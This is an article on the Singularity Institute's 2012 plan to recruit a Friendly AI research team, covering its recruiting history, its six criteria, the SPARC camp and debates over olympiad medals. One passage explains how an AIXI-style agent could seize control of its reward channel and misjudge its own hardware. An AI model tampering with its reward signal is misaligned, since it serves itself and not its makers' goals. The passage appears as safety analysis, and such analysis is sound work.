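# "Building toward a Friendly AI team": the Singularity Institute's 2012 plan to recruit researchers

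## The Singularity Institute and its search for researchers before June 2012

"Building toward a Friendly AI team" is a short post that Luke Muehlhauser published on 6 June 2012 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality. Muehlhauser was executive director of the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area. In it, he explained how the Institute hoped to find and train the researchers who would work out how to build a safe superhuman AI. The post was one of a series on ways to spend money on reducing the risk from AI. Over roughly the previous decade, the Institute had tried other ways of finding such researchers.

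Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence ("SIAI" in older documents) in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. At first the founders meant to build an advanced AI themselves. In a notice at the head of *The Plan to Singularity*, an early strategy document, Yudkowsky wrote that a better understanding of "seed AI" might make it possible to develop one with fewer resources than he had thought. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines the term as an artificial general intelligence (AGI, software with the broad competence of a human mind) that starts as a modest program and keeps rewriting its own source code without human help until it reaches or passes human ability.

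By 2007 outsiders knew the Institute for its concern with safety. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported from the Institute's second annual Singularity Summit, which drew about 600 people. He wrote that the Institute's chief goal was to make sure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans.

### Friendly AI as a mathematical problem

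Friendly AI (FAI) was the Institute's term for a highly capable AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. The Institute's researchers argued that an AI able to improve its own design might go from roughly human level to far beyond it too fast for anyone to intervene. They called this a hard takeoff, and concluded that the AI's goals had to be right beforehand.

Getting an AI's goals right once would not be enough, because a program that rewrites itself also rewrites the part that holds its goals and the part that does the rewriting. Engineers can't test later versions that don't exist yet, but in principle they could prove that each version will build a successor with the same goals. On his website, Yudkowsky described his research programme as a formal theory of how a mind would modify itself, including the part that does the modifying. No such theory existed. In *Reaching young math/compsci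 talent*, another post in the 2012 series, Muehlhauser wrote that the Institute recruited in mathematics and computer science because much of the work would require people to invent new mathematics.

Yudkowsky also thought that most of the knowledge needed to build Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of AGI in general. If so, good results would help careless builders as much as careful ones. He was reluctant to release such results, so he had little to show the people he wanted to recruit.

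### "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer"

Yudkowsky wrote his early recruiting essay, "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer", in 2002 or 2003. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (jefftk, 2017) quotes passages in which he set aside a limited number of places for "nongeniuses", who would handle tasks that the team could separate from the deep questions of AI. He warned that competition for these places would be very tight. He wanted programming ability, experience and sustained reliable output from these recruits, and thought some cognitive science would help. He was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", though he would not hold such youthful recklessness against anyone. He added that he had written much of the page to scare people away, and that the people he ended up hiring would have needed only a hint.

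The standard for the core team was higher still. In a 2009 comment on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, one reader of the essay remembered several pages on how even the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, followed by a statement that the team would probably work in Java. Another said the essay always made them think of Reid Barton, who won four gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), but suspected that Yudkowsky had meant a lower standard.

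The essay also put off people the Institute could have used. One commenter had thought that the Institute wanted only donors and programmers, and had only just applied after others said otherwise. Yudkowsky replied that the essay described the final programming team, not everyone who might work for the Institute, and that it needed updating. On Java, he explained that he had wanted a fast, thoroughly debugged language other than C++. By 2009 he thought the language hardly mattered, because "AI is not a coding problem". He had begun to look for someone more like a mathematician than a programmer, and he told applicants who wanted his attention to mention the International Mathematical Olympiad.

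The essay continued to do harm for years. In 2017 a machine learning researcher told jefftk it was plainly the work of a crank, and jefftk had at first taken it for a parody. When asked about it, Yudkowsky skimmed it and said he saw it roughly as a scientist sees an old paper with poor conclusions, which is milder than retracting it.

After the essay, Yudkowsky continued to believe that hardly anyone could do the work. In *Above-Average AI Scientists* he recalled having trouble explaining to an eager volunteer that the man "didn't have a hope". The volunteer answered that if a master's degree in chemistry was not proof of enough intelligence, Yudkowsky would have little luck finding anybody. Yudkowsky responded that people have trouble distinguishing levels of ability above their own. That is plausible, but it also applies to recruiters, which may be one reason he relied on outside markers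 such as olympiad results.

### Interns and visiting fellows

The Institute's next search was much broader. In spring 2009 it published *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, and Anna Salamon, a staff member, screened the applicants. The call listed eight traits, starting with "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy". Most of the others were skills useful to a small research charity, such as writing academic papers, reading quickly across the sciences, marketing, building web applications, running events and getting dull things done without supervision. Applicants only had to be capable, rational and interested in reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. The Institute would give special consideration to promising young people but mostly wanted older people with real successes. By 2012 Muehlhauser preferred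 young people because he thought they were more open to radical ideas, less entrenched in careers and better at inventing mathematics.

Fifteen LessWrong readers spent the summer of 2009 working in a big house in Santa Clara. In December, Salamon turned the scheme into a rolling visiting fellowship. The list of desirable traits grew to fourteen and now included management experience, extraversion, a legal background and any difference from the typical LessWrong reader that might expose a blind spot. Fellows got room, board and, if they needed it, airfare, but no other stipend. They could work on decision theory and other "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI", on papers about questions such as the speed of an AI takeoff, on a forecasting website, or on the LessWrong wiki.

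Salamon's tone was the opposite of Yudkowsky's. She wrote that more than one brilliant person had failed to get in touch because they doubted they were good enough, and added, "That kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it." Nineteen people had emailed by the time she checked her spam folder for a missing application. Yudkowsky conceded in the same thread that Salamon and her colleagues could cooperate with a far wider range of people than he could.

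A Swedish software developer who took part in the 2009 summer programme described spending five weeks working on the Summit website, the forecasting project and papers with Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton, two members of the Institute's circle. He had worried beforehand that he wasn't talented enough. He later returned to the house, mainly to look for a programming job in the Bay Area so that he could donate part of his pay. Judging by his account, the programme was good at producing helpers and supporters. But the call for applicants listed mathematical brilliance as only one of fourteen bonuses, and it didn't offer gifted mathematicians a defined problem or a salary. The Institute advertised again in May 2010 with *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*.

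### Writing as a way to find colleagues

Yudkowsky spent these years writing, partly to attract colleagues. The Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality, appeared from 2006 on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong. In 2010 he began *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMoR), a fan novel that the Institute later used to reach mathematics students. He thought it was impossible to write a job advertisement for the skills he needed, because no profession taught them, and said LessWrong was probably as close as one could get. When a critic suggested hiring from Google, Intel or DARPA, he answered that this was not nearly high-end enough. He wanted a very small group of olympiad winners, other young stars, and older stars with experience.

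A reader who was working on a doctorate and had met many of these stars at the programming olympiad doubted that olympiads were such a good filter. The reader argued that skill at solving small, predefined problems quickly does not necessarily carry over to research, which requires building up a body of work and guessing which direction will succeed. They had also met equally brilliant people at Google.

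In late 2011 another reader pointed out that several years of writing had not brought the Institute a single full-time Friendly AI researcher. Shulman, by then on the staff, did not dispute this. He said that more talented people were showing interest, some of them in AI doctoral programmes, but that there was hardly a core team or research programme for them to join. He was fairly confident that, with abundant funding, he could assemble competent researchers from people he already knew. He was less sure of getting many world-class researchers, and noted that the Manhattan Project had 21 past or future Nobel laureates.

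The reader then asked how able a team would have to be for its attempt to do more good than harm. The reader argued that a team could prove a design safe and still be wrong, just as cryptographers, after decades of practice, are sometimes wrong about the security of their systems. Shulman answered that scientific talent might be the wrong thing to measure, because it makes both good and bad outcomes more likely. He put more weight on rationality, motives and a culture in which researchers would abandon any design they could not show to be safe. His answer is a strong reason to screen recruits for character as well as ability, but neither he nor anyone else had a test of character as objective as an olympiad score.

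### What the Institute had to show in 2011

Shulman said that technical work on Friendly AI had come disproportionately from Yudkowsky and, to a lesser extent, Marcello Herreshoff. Nobody on the staff had a PhD. The main technical document was Yudkowsky's draft on timeless decision theory, a proposal for how an agent should choose when others can predict or copy its reasoning. Shulman reported that the philosopher David Chalmers had called the decision theory work a major advance but was frustrated that the Institute had not done more to bring it to academic philosophers. Yudkowsky had little patience for such outreach, and ranked writing up the mathematics for publication below his planned book on rationality. A reader asked him why, and suggested that strong technical papers would be better than the book at attracting the rare people he wanted.

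In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed the Institute with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported its work. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), a transcript both men edited, Tallinn said he knew little about the Institute's research and considered its discovery of the Friendly AI problem by far its most important contribution. He agreed that tools for making AI safer would be worth more than awareness. Karnofsky replied that the question was "whether this team, at this time, is capable of building tools".

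He saw few of the technical credentials or accomplishments he would expect from people with such aims. He proposed commercial products as a test. If the Institute had unusual insight into AGI, it ought to be able to produce something valuable in a harmless area such as speech recognition or translation, and the attempt would hold it to account. Tallinn compared this to demanding that the cure for a terminal disease also have some other use. Tallinn put the chance of death from an AGI disaster in double digits, so he preferred almost any serious attempt to waiting. As a lifelong programmer, he also vouched for the staff as very intelligent and immersed in the problem.

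Tallinn's analogy is a fair reply to the demand for products, but it does not address the doubt behind the demand, which was how anyone could tell whether the team was making progress. He vouched for the staff's intelligence, not for anything they had built. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and co-founded the AI company Anthropic a decade later, raised an objection that a better team would not have answered. He found the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that he thought they would most likely not apply at all to what actually happened.

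LessWrong readers raised the same points with Muehlhauser when he took over. In the comments on *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011), which Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog, the user bryjnar asked where the progress was if the Institute was working on the most important problems in mathematics and computer science. Bryjnar acknowledged that the decision theory draft showed some work was going on, but said it needed tightening and would benefit from submission to a journal. Muehlhauser replied "I couldn't agree more" to the complaint that an institute which doesn't publish will appear to lack rigour. He listed several papers in progress, and said that only one, on open problems in Friendly AI, might count as significant research progress. The rest would summarise the basics, which nobody had yet written down clearly enough for newcomers to build on.

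Another user, XiXiDu, predicted that the Institute would judge most real progress too dangerous to publish. bryjnar replied that this would leave the Institute stuck, because it needed people to take it seriously to attract money and researchers but could not release the evidence that would persuade them. lukeprog answered that quite a lot of the research could happen in the open. A third reader suggested that the Institute be rigorous wherever publication was safe and let people infer the rest. That would have worked only if the Institute had published a good deal, which it had not yet done.

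Meanwhile, Muehlhauser was asking potential collaborators to write to him, and he posted one reply as encouragement. The sender, a first-year mathematics student, had cared about existential risk since age twelve and expected to score about 30 out of 120 on the Putnam, a hard contest for North American undergraduates. The student wanted to work on the theory of Friendly AI and asked about the visiting fellows programme.

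Jasen Murray, who ran that programme, resigned at the end of summer 2011, as Muehlhauser explained in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. According to an interview on MIRI's website, the Institute hired Muehlhauser as a researcher on 1 September 2011, along with Louie Helm as director of development. A summer fundraising drive had just brought in $250,000. Under a new strategic plan, the Institute would hand rationality training to a separate organisation so that it could concentrate on Friendly AI research. Muehlhauser became executive director before the end of the year.

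He began publishing monthly progress reports and promised an annual one. He said he had started from almost nothing on transparency and had many other problems to fix. In spring 2012 the Institute was still running on less than $1 million a year. Yudkowsky planned to finish his book, study mathematics for at least a year, and then return to the theory of self-modifying AI. He wanted to study mathematics because of what he called a sense of inadequacy. In May Karnofsky published his doubts at length.

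## The June 2012 plan: whom the Institute wanted and how it would find them

On 25 May 2012, two weeks after Karnofsky's critique, Muehlhauser began a series of posts for donors, *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction* (2012), on projects that gifts to the Institute could pay for. The projects he had proposed by 6 June included short primers on important topics, research on strategy, and an effort to make AGI researchers more conscious of safety. Some of the projects were already running, according to MIRI's *Progress Report, May 2012*, and the Institute would start others if it raised enough money. In July it referred donors to the series from the page for its fundraising drive, *Summer Challenge* (2012). Four backers had promised to match gifts up to $150,000, so the drive was meant to raise up to $300,000.

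Muehlhauser priced some of these projects in detail. In the first post, *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* (2012), he proposed an online encyclopedia of AI risk written by selected authors. He estimated about $48,000 for staff time, $384,000 for remote researchers over two years and $30,000 for the site. The total, $462,000, was about one and a half times what the Institute could hope to raise in its summer drive.

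*Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012) came at the end of the series. Within about a week, John Maxwell, a LessWrong user, treated the series as finished and asked readers for more ideas in *Brainstorming additional AI risk reduction ideas* (2012). Muehlhauser wrote that the steps toward the team would cost money but gave no figure.

### Useful with or without a team

Muehlhauser called building toward a Friendly AI team a key part of the Institute's strategy. He left open whether a team at the Institute was the right way to a good outcome, a question for "much strategic research and debate". But he argued for starting anyway, because the effort would be useful even if the Institute later gave up the idea of hosting a team. The Institute would have to become larger and better run, and a better-run Institute would do more good whatever it ended up working on. It would also have to find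 or train people who were very able, trustworthy and deeply concerned about AI risk, and they would be valuable to many kinds of AI risk reduction.

If the premises are true, donors would get something for their money, but not necessarily more than they would from the encyclopedia or the primers. Muehlhauser did not make that comparison. The argument also assumes that people chosen for one job would suit another. If the Institute decided to concentrate on persuading governments or AI companies, it would probably not start by looking for olympiad mathematicians. The argument counts the recruits only as a benefit, although later in the same post Muehlhauser worried that a team member might leave with dangerous knowledge. Some readers thought that announcing a team would itself do damage.

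The organisational half of the plan was mostly routine administration. Muehlhauser listed the Institute's gains over the previous nine months, including a donor database, a strategic plan, a team of remote contractors and "an office we actually use to work together on projects". The Institute was now hiring a bookkeeper, rebuilding its website, preparing slides for major donors, and writing standard policies to reduce the risk of a distracting tax audit. It was also spinning off its rationality training as the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and it wanted the Singularity Summit to make a profit and do more for AI safety.

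The rest of the list was more ambitious. Muehlhauser wanted a board of trustees devoted to fundraising and an endowment to pay core researchers. He also planned to ask department heads and experienced investigators, at places such as the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the Santa Fe Institute, how to start and run an advanced technical research team, and to follow their advice. The Institute had never run such a team, so consulting them may have been the most useful item on the list.

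### What the team would do

Muehlhauser said little about the team's daily work in June, but gave more detail on 10 July in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), his long answer to Karnofsky. Karnofsky had suggested that developers could build "tool AI", software that works out plans and shows them to a person, as Google Maps shows a route, instead of acting on its own. He thought such software might make earlier work on Friendly AI irrelevant.

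Muehlhauser answered with Yudkowsky's description of a "Friendly AI programmer", whose main skill, despite the title, is to read a mathematical specification of an AI and see what the AI would do in the real world. Yudkowsky's example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent that always takes the actions it expects to bring the most reward. AIXI receives its reward as a signal through an input channel. A specialist who reads the equations will notice that the agent can get more reward by seizing control of this channel than by doing what its makers wanted. The specialist will also notice that AIXI treats itself as separate from the world it is modelling. Its model leaves out the possibility that its own hardware can break, so it "may drop an anvil on its own head".

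After finding a fault, the specialist would try to write better mathematics. In Yudkowsky's second example, from decision theory, someone reads a formal rule for making choices, sees that an agent following it would give in to blackmail, and devises a rule without that weakness. Yudkowsky argued that people building a tool AI would need the same skill, because the software would still have to model the world and work out what its user wanted. He compared the opposing view to supposing that a machine learning professional who optimises sales for an orange company could not do the same for a banana company.

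Muehlhauser added that the team would not pick one design for Friendly AI and hope it stayed relevant. Part of the team's expertise would be judging which research was likely to matter as AI developed. This strengthens his June argument, since people with such skills would be useful for more than one kind of AI, but it helps less if the best strategy turned out not to be technical.

Muehlhauser's two descriptions of the job are not fully consistent. In June he wrote that most of the work would be on AI architectures (the design of the AI itself) rather than "Friendliness theory". In July he stressed finding faults in designs and judging what research to do. A team that designs powerful AI has much more to keep secret than a team that explains why other people's designs would fail, and the need for secrecy explains some of the qualities he wanted in recruits.

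### Six criteria

Muehlhauser half-jokingly called the people he wanted "superhero mathematicians". He listed six criteria for them, which he said were some of the biggest but not the only ones.

The first was very high intelligence, especially in mathematics, "probably at the IMO medal-winning level". He wanted this because the team would have to create a lot of new mathematics. When a reader took him to mean that only medallists qualified, he pointed out that he had written "level". One of SPARC's organisers, himself a medallist, added that most people with that much ability have no medal and that some medallists fall short of it.

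Recruits also had to be trustworthy, which in practice meant being able to keep the team's results to themselves. Muehlhauser feared that the team's work on AI architectures could become more dangerous if it reached a wider community that cared less about safety.

He wanted altruistic people because the fate of humanity might depend on the team. He specified "robustly altruistic", presumably because a successful team would have an unusual opportunity to serve its own interests.

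The fourth criterion was hard work and determination. Friendly AI was a very difficult problem, and Muehlhauser wanted people with an attitude of "shut up and do the impossible", a slogan from Yudkowsky's essays.

Members would also need a deep commitment to AI risk reduction. A hedge fund or Google could offer a gifted mathematician far more money than the Institute could, and anyone who accepted would take "potentially dangerous knowledge" with them. Commitment therefore served a similar purpose to trustworthiness, which guarded against leaks.

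Finally, members had to be unusually rational, so that they would avoid philosophical confusion, work effectively and get along as a group. Avoiding confusion mattered because the team would have to decide what a word such as "friendly" should mean in mathematical terms before it could prove theorems, and a mistake in that definition would undermine every proof that followed.

Few people would meet even three or four of these criteria. Muehlhauser wrote that the number of people on Earth who met all of them "may be very close to 0", especially because of the requirement to be committed to reducing AI risk. He added that qualification after a reader told him that the sentence sounded terribly arrogant until one remembered the requirement. The qualification matters because there were plenty of brilliant and decent mathematicians in 2012, but hardly any had thought about AI risk, let alone decided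 to spend their careers on it.

### From mathematical talent to a three-month trial

If almost nobody qualified, the Institute would have to train people until they did. Muehlhauser thought that mathematical ability was harder to change than the other qualities, though he gave no evidence for this, so he proposed to look for the ability first and try to develop the rest. He called the strategy very rough. It had five steps:

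1. Find people with enough mathematical ability.
2. Teach them about AI risk and rationality.
3. Concentrate on the few who become deeply committed to both.
4. Choose the most altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working and determined of those, perhaps with some training in these qualities too.
5. Try them out for three months and keep the best few for the team.

This reversed the Institute's usual order of recruiting. Readers of Yudkowsky's essays and applicants for the visiting fellowships were mostly interested in AI risk already, and the staff then had to find out how able they were. Under the new plan, the Institute would start with students it knew were able and would have to get them interested in AI risk.

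The figures below are invented, because Muehlhauser did not estimate how many people would get through each step. They only illustrate how such a process behaves. They start with 1,000 young people a year who reach the required level in mathematics. One reader put the number of IMO medallists at under 500 a year, and the plan also allowed for people of similar ability without medals.

| Stage | Invented pass rate | People left each year |
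|---|---|---|
| Reach the required level in mathematics | – | 1,000 |
| Hear from the Institute and accept training | 10% | 100 |
| Become deeply committed to AI risk reduction and rationality | 5% | 5 |
| Meet the standard of character and diligence | 40% | 2 |
| Succeed in the three-month trial | 50% | 1 |

At these rates the Institute would gain one researcher a year and need eight years to assemble a team of eight, even if nobody left. A figure as high as 40% for character seems plausible, because someone willing to give up other careers for AI risk is probably more altruistic than most people.

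Doubling any one of the rates would double the number of recruits, but some rates have much more room to rise than others. If every candidate passed the trial, the Institute would gain two people a year instead of one. Even if everyone also passed the test of character, it would gain only five. The Institute could reach more students, but it would have to pay to train each of them. The commitment rate matters most because it is the lowest in the example and the hardest to guess. If it were 0.5% instead of 5%, the Institute would find one researcher every ten years.

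### Reaching young mathematicians

Muehlhauser had described the beginning of this process four days earlier, on 2 June, in *Reaching young math/compsci talent*. He preferred young recruits partly because he thought that the mind declines with age and that young people are better at inventing new mathematics as a result.

That claim led to an argument in the comments. One reader cited a 1988 review by Simonton, which found that mathematicians' output peaks in their late twenties or early thirties and later falls to less than a quarter of its maximum, though the average quality of each contribution did not seem to depend on age. The same reader also remembered once citing other studies that found middle-aged scientists the most productive, and could not say which version was correct. The evidence was mixed, but the other reasons for recruiting young people, that they were more open to radical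 ideas and less settled in careers, don't depend on it. Those reasons also matter more, because the hardest step in the plan was winning people's commitment.

Another reader observed that Yudkowsky was already 32 and asked whether the Institute would turn away the mathematical physicist Edward Witten, then 60. Muehlhauser replied that it obviously would not, and that recruiting the young did not mean excluding anyone older.

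He wrote that Yudkowsky's novel HPMoR was one of the best tools for reaching young talent, because a surprisingly large share of people in mathematics and computer science departments read it. He gave no numbers. The Institute planned to print the first few chapters cheaply in Taiwan and distribute them to leading departments. It also planned to send bright students copies of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays from Oxford University Press. One reader warned that unsolicited books might look like the work of cranks. Another thought the publisher's name would prevent this.

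The third project under way was SPARC, a free summer camp for high-school students with exceptional mathematical ability. Muehlhauser expected it to cost roughly $30,000 and gave no cost for any other item in the post. Staff at the Institute and CFAR were developing it with Paul Christiano, a research associate of the Institute and an IMO silver medallist. The Institute, in its *Progress Report, April 2012*, called the camp a major step forward in locating "elite young math talent" that might be useful in its research.

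The organisers relied heavily on mathematics contests to choose students, and mailed invitations to many of those they wanted. MIRI told donors in July that most of the students admitted had placed in the top 50 of the USA Mathematical Olympiad or done equally well in a similar contest. The camp ran from 6 to 13 August at the University of California, Berkeley. In MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter*, Christiano described the teaching as a roughly even mix of "LessWrong-style rationality" and the technical foundations of probabilistic reasoning.

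*SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*, written by one of the following year's instructors, describes the camp's aims more fully. The camp had tried to give students mathematical tools for large decisions, such as judging the effects of a public policy or the efficiency of a charity. It had also taught them to notice common biases in their own and other people's choices, including choice of career. The third aim was to improve their productivity and social skills so that they could join teams working on important problems.

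Muehlhauser wrote that SPARC would have no classes on existential risk, though he expected the camp to draw young talent toward "efficient altruism in general". SPARC could therefore carry out the first step of his plan and half of the second. A reader asked why the Institute should run its own camp when it could wait for the graduates of better-funded camps with long experience, such as Ross and PROMYS. Muehlhauser answered that those camps did not teach the same things "and they don't put these young students into contact with us." He seems to have counted on using that contact to bring up AI risk later.

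The Institute would have needed more money to make such contact systematic. Muehlhauser's second list, of things the Institute could do with enough funding, included a network of mathematically gifted people who already worked on existential risk. They would hold planned conversations with promising students, so that each interested student always had a "next person" to talk to. This proposal was the most likely to raise the commitment rate, but it had no budget or start date. The list also included sponsoring the IMO and a high-school programming contest run by TopCoder, and sending people to both.

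The last item was a document called *Open Problems in Friendly AI*. Muehlhauser hoped it would attract even mathematicians who did not think AI risk was important, because they would see "sexy, interesting problems" to work on. He had first suggested it as an intern in April 2011, and he argued that the Institute could safely explain some of its technical research agenda to outsiders. In *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (2012) he planned for a fairly large group of researchers to turn a series of posts into a proper academic document over several months. He estimated that it would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000 for other contributors, which was inexpensive by the standards of the series. The document would have given gifted students a defined set of problems to try, which the visiting fellowships had lacked.

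### Why the Institute was not yet hiring a team

In the June post, Muehlhauser set out a plan for building toward a team but did not invite anyone to join one. He implied the reasons when he wrote that hardly anyone qualified and that every step cost money. He stated them openly in July, after Karnofsky complained that the Institute seemed to spend most of its time on things other than developing AI or a theory of Friendliness.

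Muehlhauser agreed that the Institute had worked mostly on "movement-building", such as LessWrong, HPMoR and the Singularity Summit. He said a team would need at least a few million dollars a year, and enough intelligent, altruistic people who cared about AI risk that a few of them would be potential superhero mathematicians. Until "very recently", he wrote, there had not been enough money or interest to begin seriously, and movement-building was the way to get both.

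His "very recently" suggests that he thought the time was close, but the Institute's income, still under $1 million a year, would have had to grow at least severalfold to pay for the team he described. He may have had better reason for optimism about interest, since the organisers of SPARC had just filled a camp with some of the best young mathematicians in the country. But those students had agreed to spend a free week studying rationality, a much smaller commitment than a career in Friendly AI.

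A reader of the July reply asked how donors could know they were not "merely funding a bunch of movement-building leading to no real progress". Muehlhauser replied that he was already convinced. He had been lobbying for *Open Problems in Friendly AI* since the Institute hired him as a researcher, and Yudkowsky now planned to start writing it in mid-August, after SPARC.

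## Objections to the plan and the replies, 2012–2013

### Olympiad medals as a sign of research talent

One reader commenting on *Building toward a Friendly AI team* asked, "What is with you guys and the math olympiad?" The reader had won a medal at another international science olympiad after nearly failing to finish the first round on time, and thought in hindsight that the questions had been fairly easy. Two former teammates were now studying medicine "to make money". The reader concluded that a medal was not a sign of altruism or determination. The reader added that a search among medallists would miss gifted people who had never heard of the contest, had other commitments or had put off entering.

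Others doubted that medals measured even mathematical talent. One commenter had two university friends with IMO medals, both of whom had received early tutoring and had a mathematics professor for a parent. This commenter argued that in any such test, a little practice with the usual types of problem can outweigh a lot of talent. Two others pointed out that contest winners have spent years training on artificial problems, which might not prepare them for research.

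One defender of the plan challenged critics to name a stronger predictor of raw mathematical ability than the IMO, the Putnam or a perfect score at an early age on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test. When someone suggested original research, another person replied that few teenagers get the chance to do any, and that their success depends heavily on a supervisor who chooses the problem and guides the work. A critic said that contest winners would need five to ten more years to learn enough for basic research. A defender replied that the Institute could use those years to interest them in rationality and existential risk.

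Paul Christiano, who had helped choose SPARC's students, thought that contests miss most people of comparable ability but give far fewer false positives than almost any other visible sign before a research career begins. SPARC's instructors also knew the contest community and had credibility in it. Christiano called himself "a very marginal IMO medalist" and said that people like him would usually have missed a medal.

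Economists have since measured how well scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) predict later research in mathematics. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced the 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000 and compared their scores, out of 42, with their doctorates, publications and citations in mathematics. After accounting for country and year, each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Scores on the harder problems were better predictors.

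Among people with mathematics doctorates, IMO gold medallists were fifty times as likely as graduates of the ten leading departments to win a Fields Medal, a prize for mathematicians up to the age of 40. That multiple is based on very few people, since about 0.2% of the participants, or roughly nine, won the prize.

Winning a medal might itself help a participant's career, so Agarwal and Gaule also compared participants who had just reached a medal threshold with others who had just missed it. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) report in *Finding Young Einsteins* that a higher medal did not make a doctorate more likely. Neither study separates talent from training, but that matters less to a recruiter than whether the ability lasts, and the figures suggest that it does. Opportunity also matters, since participants from low-income countries published 34% less and received 56% fewer citations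 than participants from rich countries with the same score.

The 2024 draft covers five science olympiads and the winners of 126 major science prizes from 2010 to 2023. IMO participants won 82% of the prizes that went to olympiad participants. Eleven of their prizes were outside mathematics, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to move them into a new field. In the later version, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2025) report that 3 in 100 IMO gold medallists win a major prize and that olympiad medallists win 10% of the most prestigious science prizes.

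In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players. They concluded that exceptional young performers and world-class adults are mostly different people. This finding and the one above can both be true, because if medallists win 10% of the top prizes, the other 90% still go to people without medals.

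The Institute could trust a high IMO score as a sign of mathematical ability, but by relying on contests it would miss most of the people it wanted. This mattered because hardly anyone with the mathematical ability also had the commitment, so the olympiad medallist who advised the Institute to widen its search had the better argument. Muehlhauser conceded part of the point when he replied that he had only meant medal-winning "level", though SPARC still chose its students largely by contest results.

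### Philosophers, inventors and psychologists

Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor who had independently arrived at some of Yudkowsky's ideas in decision theory, asked why the plan emphasized mathematics so heavily. He understood the Institute to want one philosopher, Yudkowsky, surrounded by mathematicians, and asked who would catch Yudkowsky's mistakes. If the Institute could not find a second such philosopher, he wrote, that was "enough reason to not build an FAI team". He preferred an even split between philosophers and mathematicians, or recruits with both skills, and wanted the recruits to suspect a flaw in every idea.

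Another commenter had the impression that the Institute's core staff nearly equated mathematical ability with philosophical ability. Someone else thought that studying mathematics and science improves a person who already has philosophical talent but turns anyone else into a mathematician or scientist, and that the staff probably held a similar view. Muehlhauser thanked Dai and said he was writing a follow-up that would include his points. He did not defend the balance of skills, which seems hard to defend because a team of mathematicians might never notice that its definition of "friendly" was mistaken.

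Another critic thought the Institute should look for inventors. The critic argued that the Wright brothers had needed little mathematics, that their most powerful tool was a wind tunnel, and that the builder of the first AGI would probably resemble them or Edison more than a professor. When someone offered Alan Turing and John von Neumann as counterexamples, the critic answered that engineers such as Tommy Flowers in Britain and Konrad Zuse in Germany had built the early computers, and that inventors can read whatever mathematicians publish. A defender replied that this works only when the mathematics already exists, and that the Institute needed mathematics nobody had produced.

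Their disagreement depended on how AI would develop. A wind tunnel is useful because a model can fail in it without doing much harm. The Institute expected that a self-improving AI could not be tested this way, so it wanted people who could find the flaws on paper. If AI improved gradually instead, its builders could run many tests, and an inventor's methods would also help with safety.

Some readers wanted psychologists on the team because its members would have to work out what people value. One opponent thought psychology "completely irrelevant" because its tools were far too inaccurate for the job. Another reader explained the hope that the team might find a general theory that could take any computing system, including a brain, interpret it as an agent with goals, and work out what that agent would want to become. The team could then skip most of what psychologists have learned. A sceptic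 thought this unlikely to succeed because science advances through data. No such theory existed, so a team without psychologists would have depended on finding one.

Two suggestions would have made recruiting easier. A young mathematician wrote that a new theory needs a few people with original ideas and many who can develop them, so the Institute could accept more average mathematicians who met its other criteria. Someone else proposed that it separate self-contained mathematical problems from the rest of the work and pay outsiders to solve them, since those people would not need training in AI or rationality.

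### Altruism, commitment and doubt

Muehlhauser wanted recruits who were altruistic and deeply committed to reducing AI risk. Dai thought a highly rational person would have reservations about both. Such a person would be very unsure which moral theory was right, and Dai counted Yudkowsky's apparent certainty about utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall) as evidence against his rationality. A rational person would also think that reducing AI risk was probably the best thing to work on, but would be ready to change their mind. If the Institute had to choose, Dai wanted it to pick the more rational candidate over the more altruistic one.

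A commenter replied that moral uncertainty should still make people more altruistic than most are. The commenter reasoned that people can often do a great deal for others while giving up little, so even someone who gives others' interests only moderate weight should help more than most people do. Dai answered that he might share more values with a less altruistic candidate. The commenter then retreated to the weaker claim that if altruism is desirable at all, a large difference in it can outweigh a small difference in rationality.

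Commitment is the harder problem for the plan. Muehlhauser required it for a practical reason, since a half-hearted researcher might leave for Google. But someone who wouldn't leave for a higher salary may also be unmoved by evidence that the work is pointless. One hostile commenter pointed out that the Institute's objectives did not include "finding out if SI's existence is at all warranted". Someone in the thread also remarked that a person able enough for the team might see that the risk was still low, or that nobody could yet reduce it. The plan would then reject that person for lacking commitment, even though their conclusion was correct.

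Karnofsky had made a related criticism of the existing staff less than four weeks before the plan appeared. He thought the Institute was too inclined to hire and listen to people who shared its preconceptions, because it believed its staff and supporters were unusually rational. He saw no good evidence for that belief. He had read most of Yudkowsky's Sequences and disagreed with very little in them, but he pointed out that enjoyable essays about basketball do not show that their writer can play. He would have accepted successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations as evidence. He feared that without such evidence the Institute would attribute disagreement to other people's inferior rationality when it should be re-examining its own arguments.

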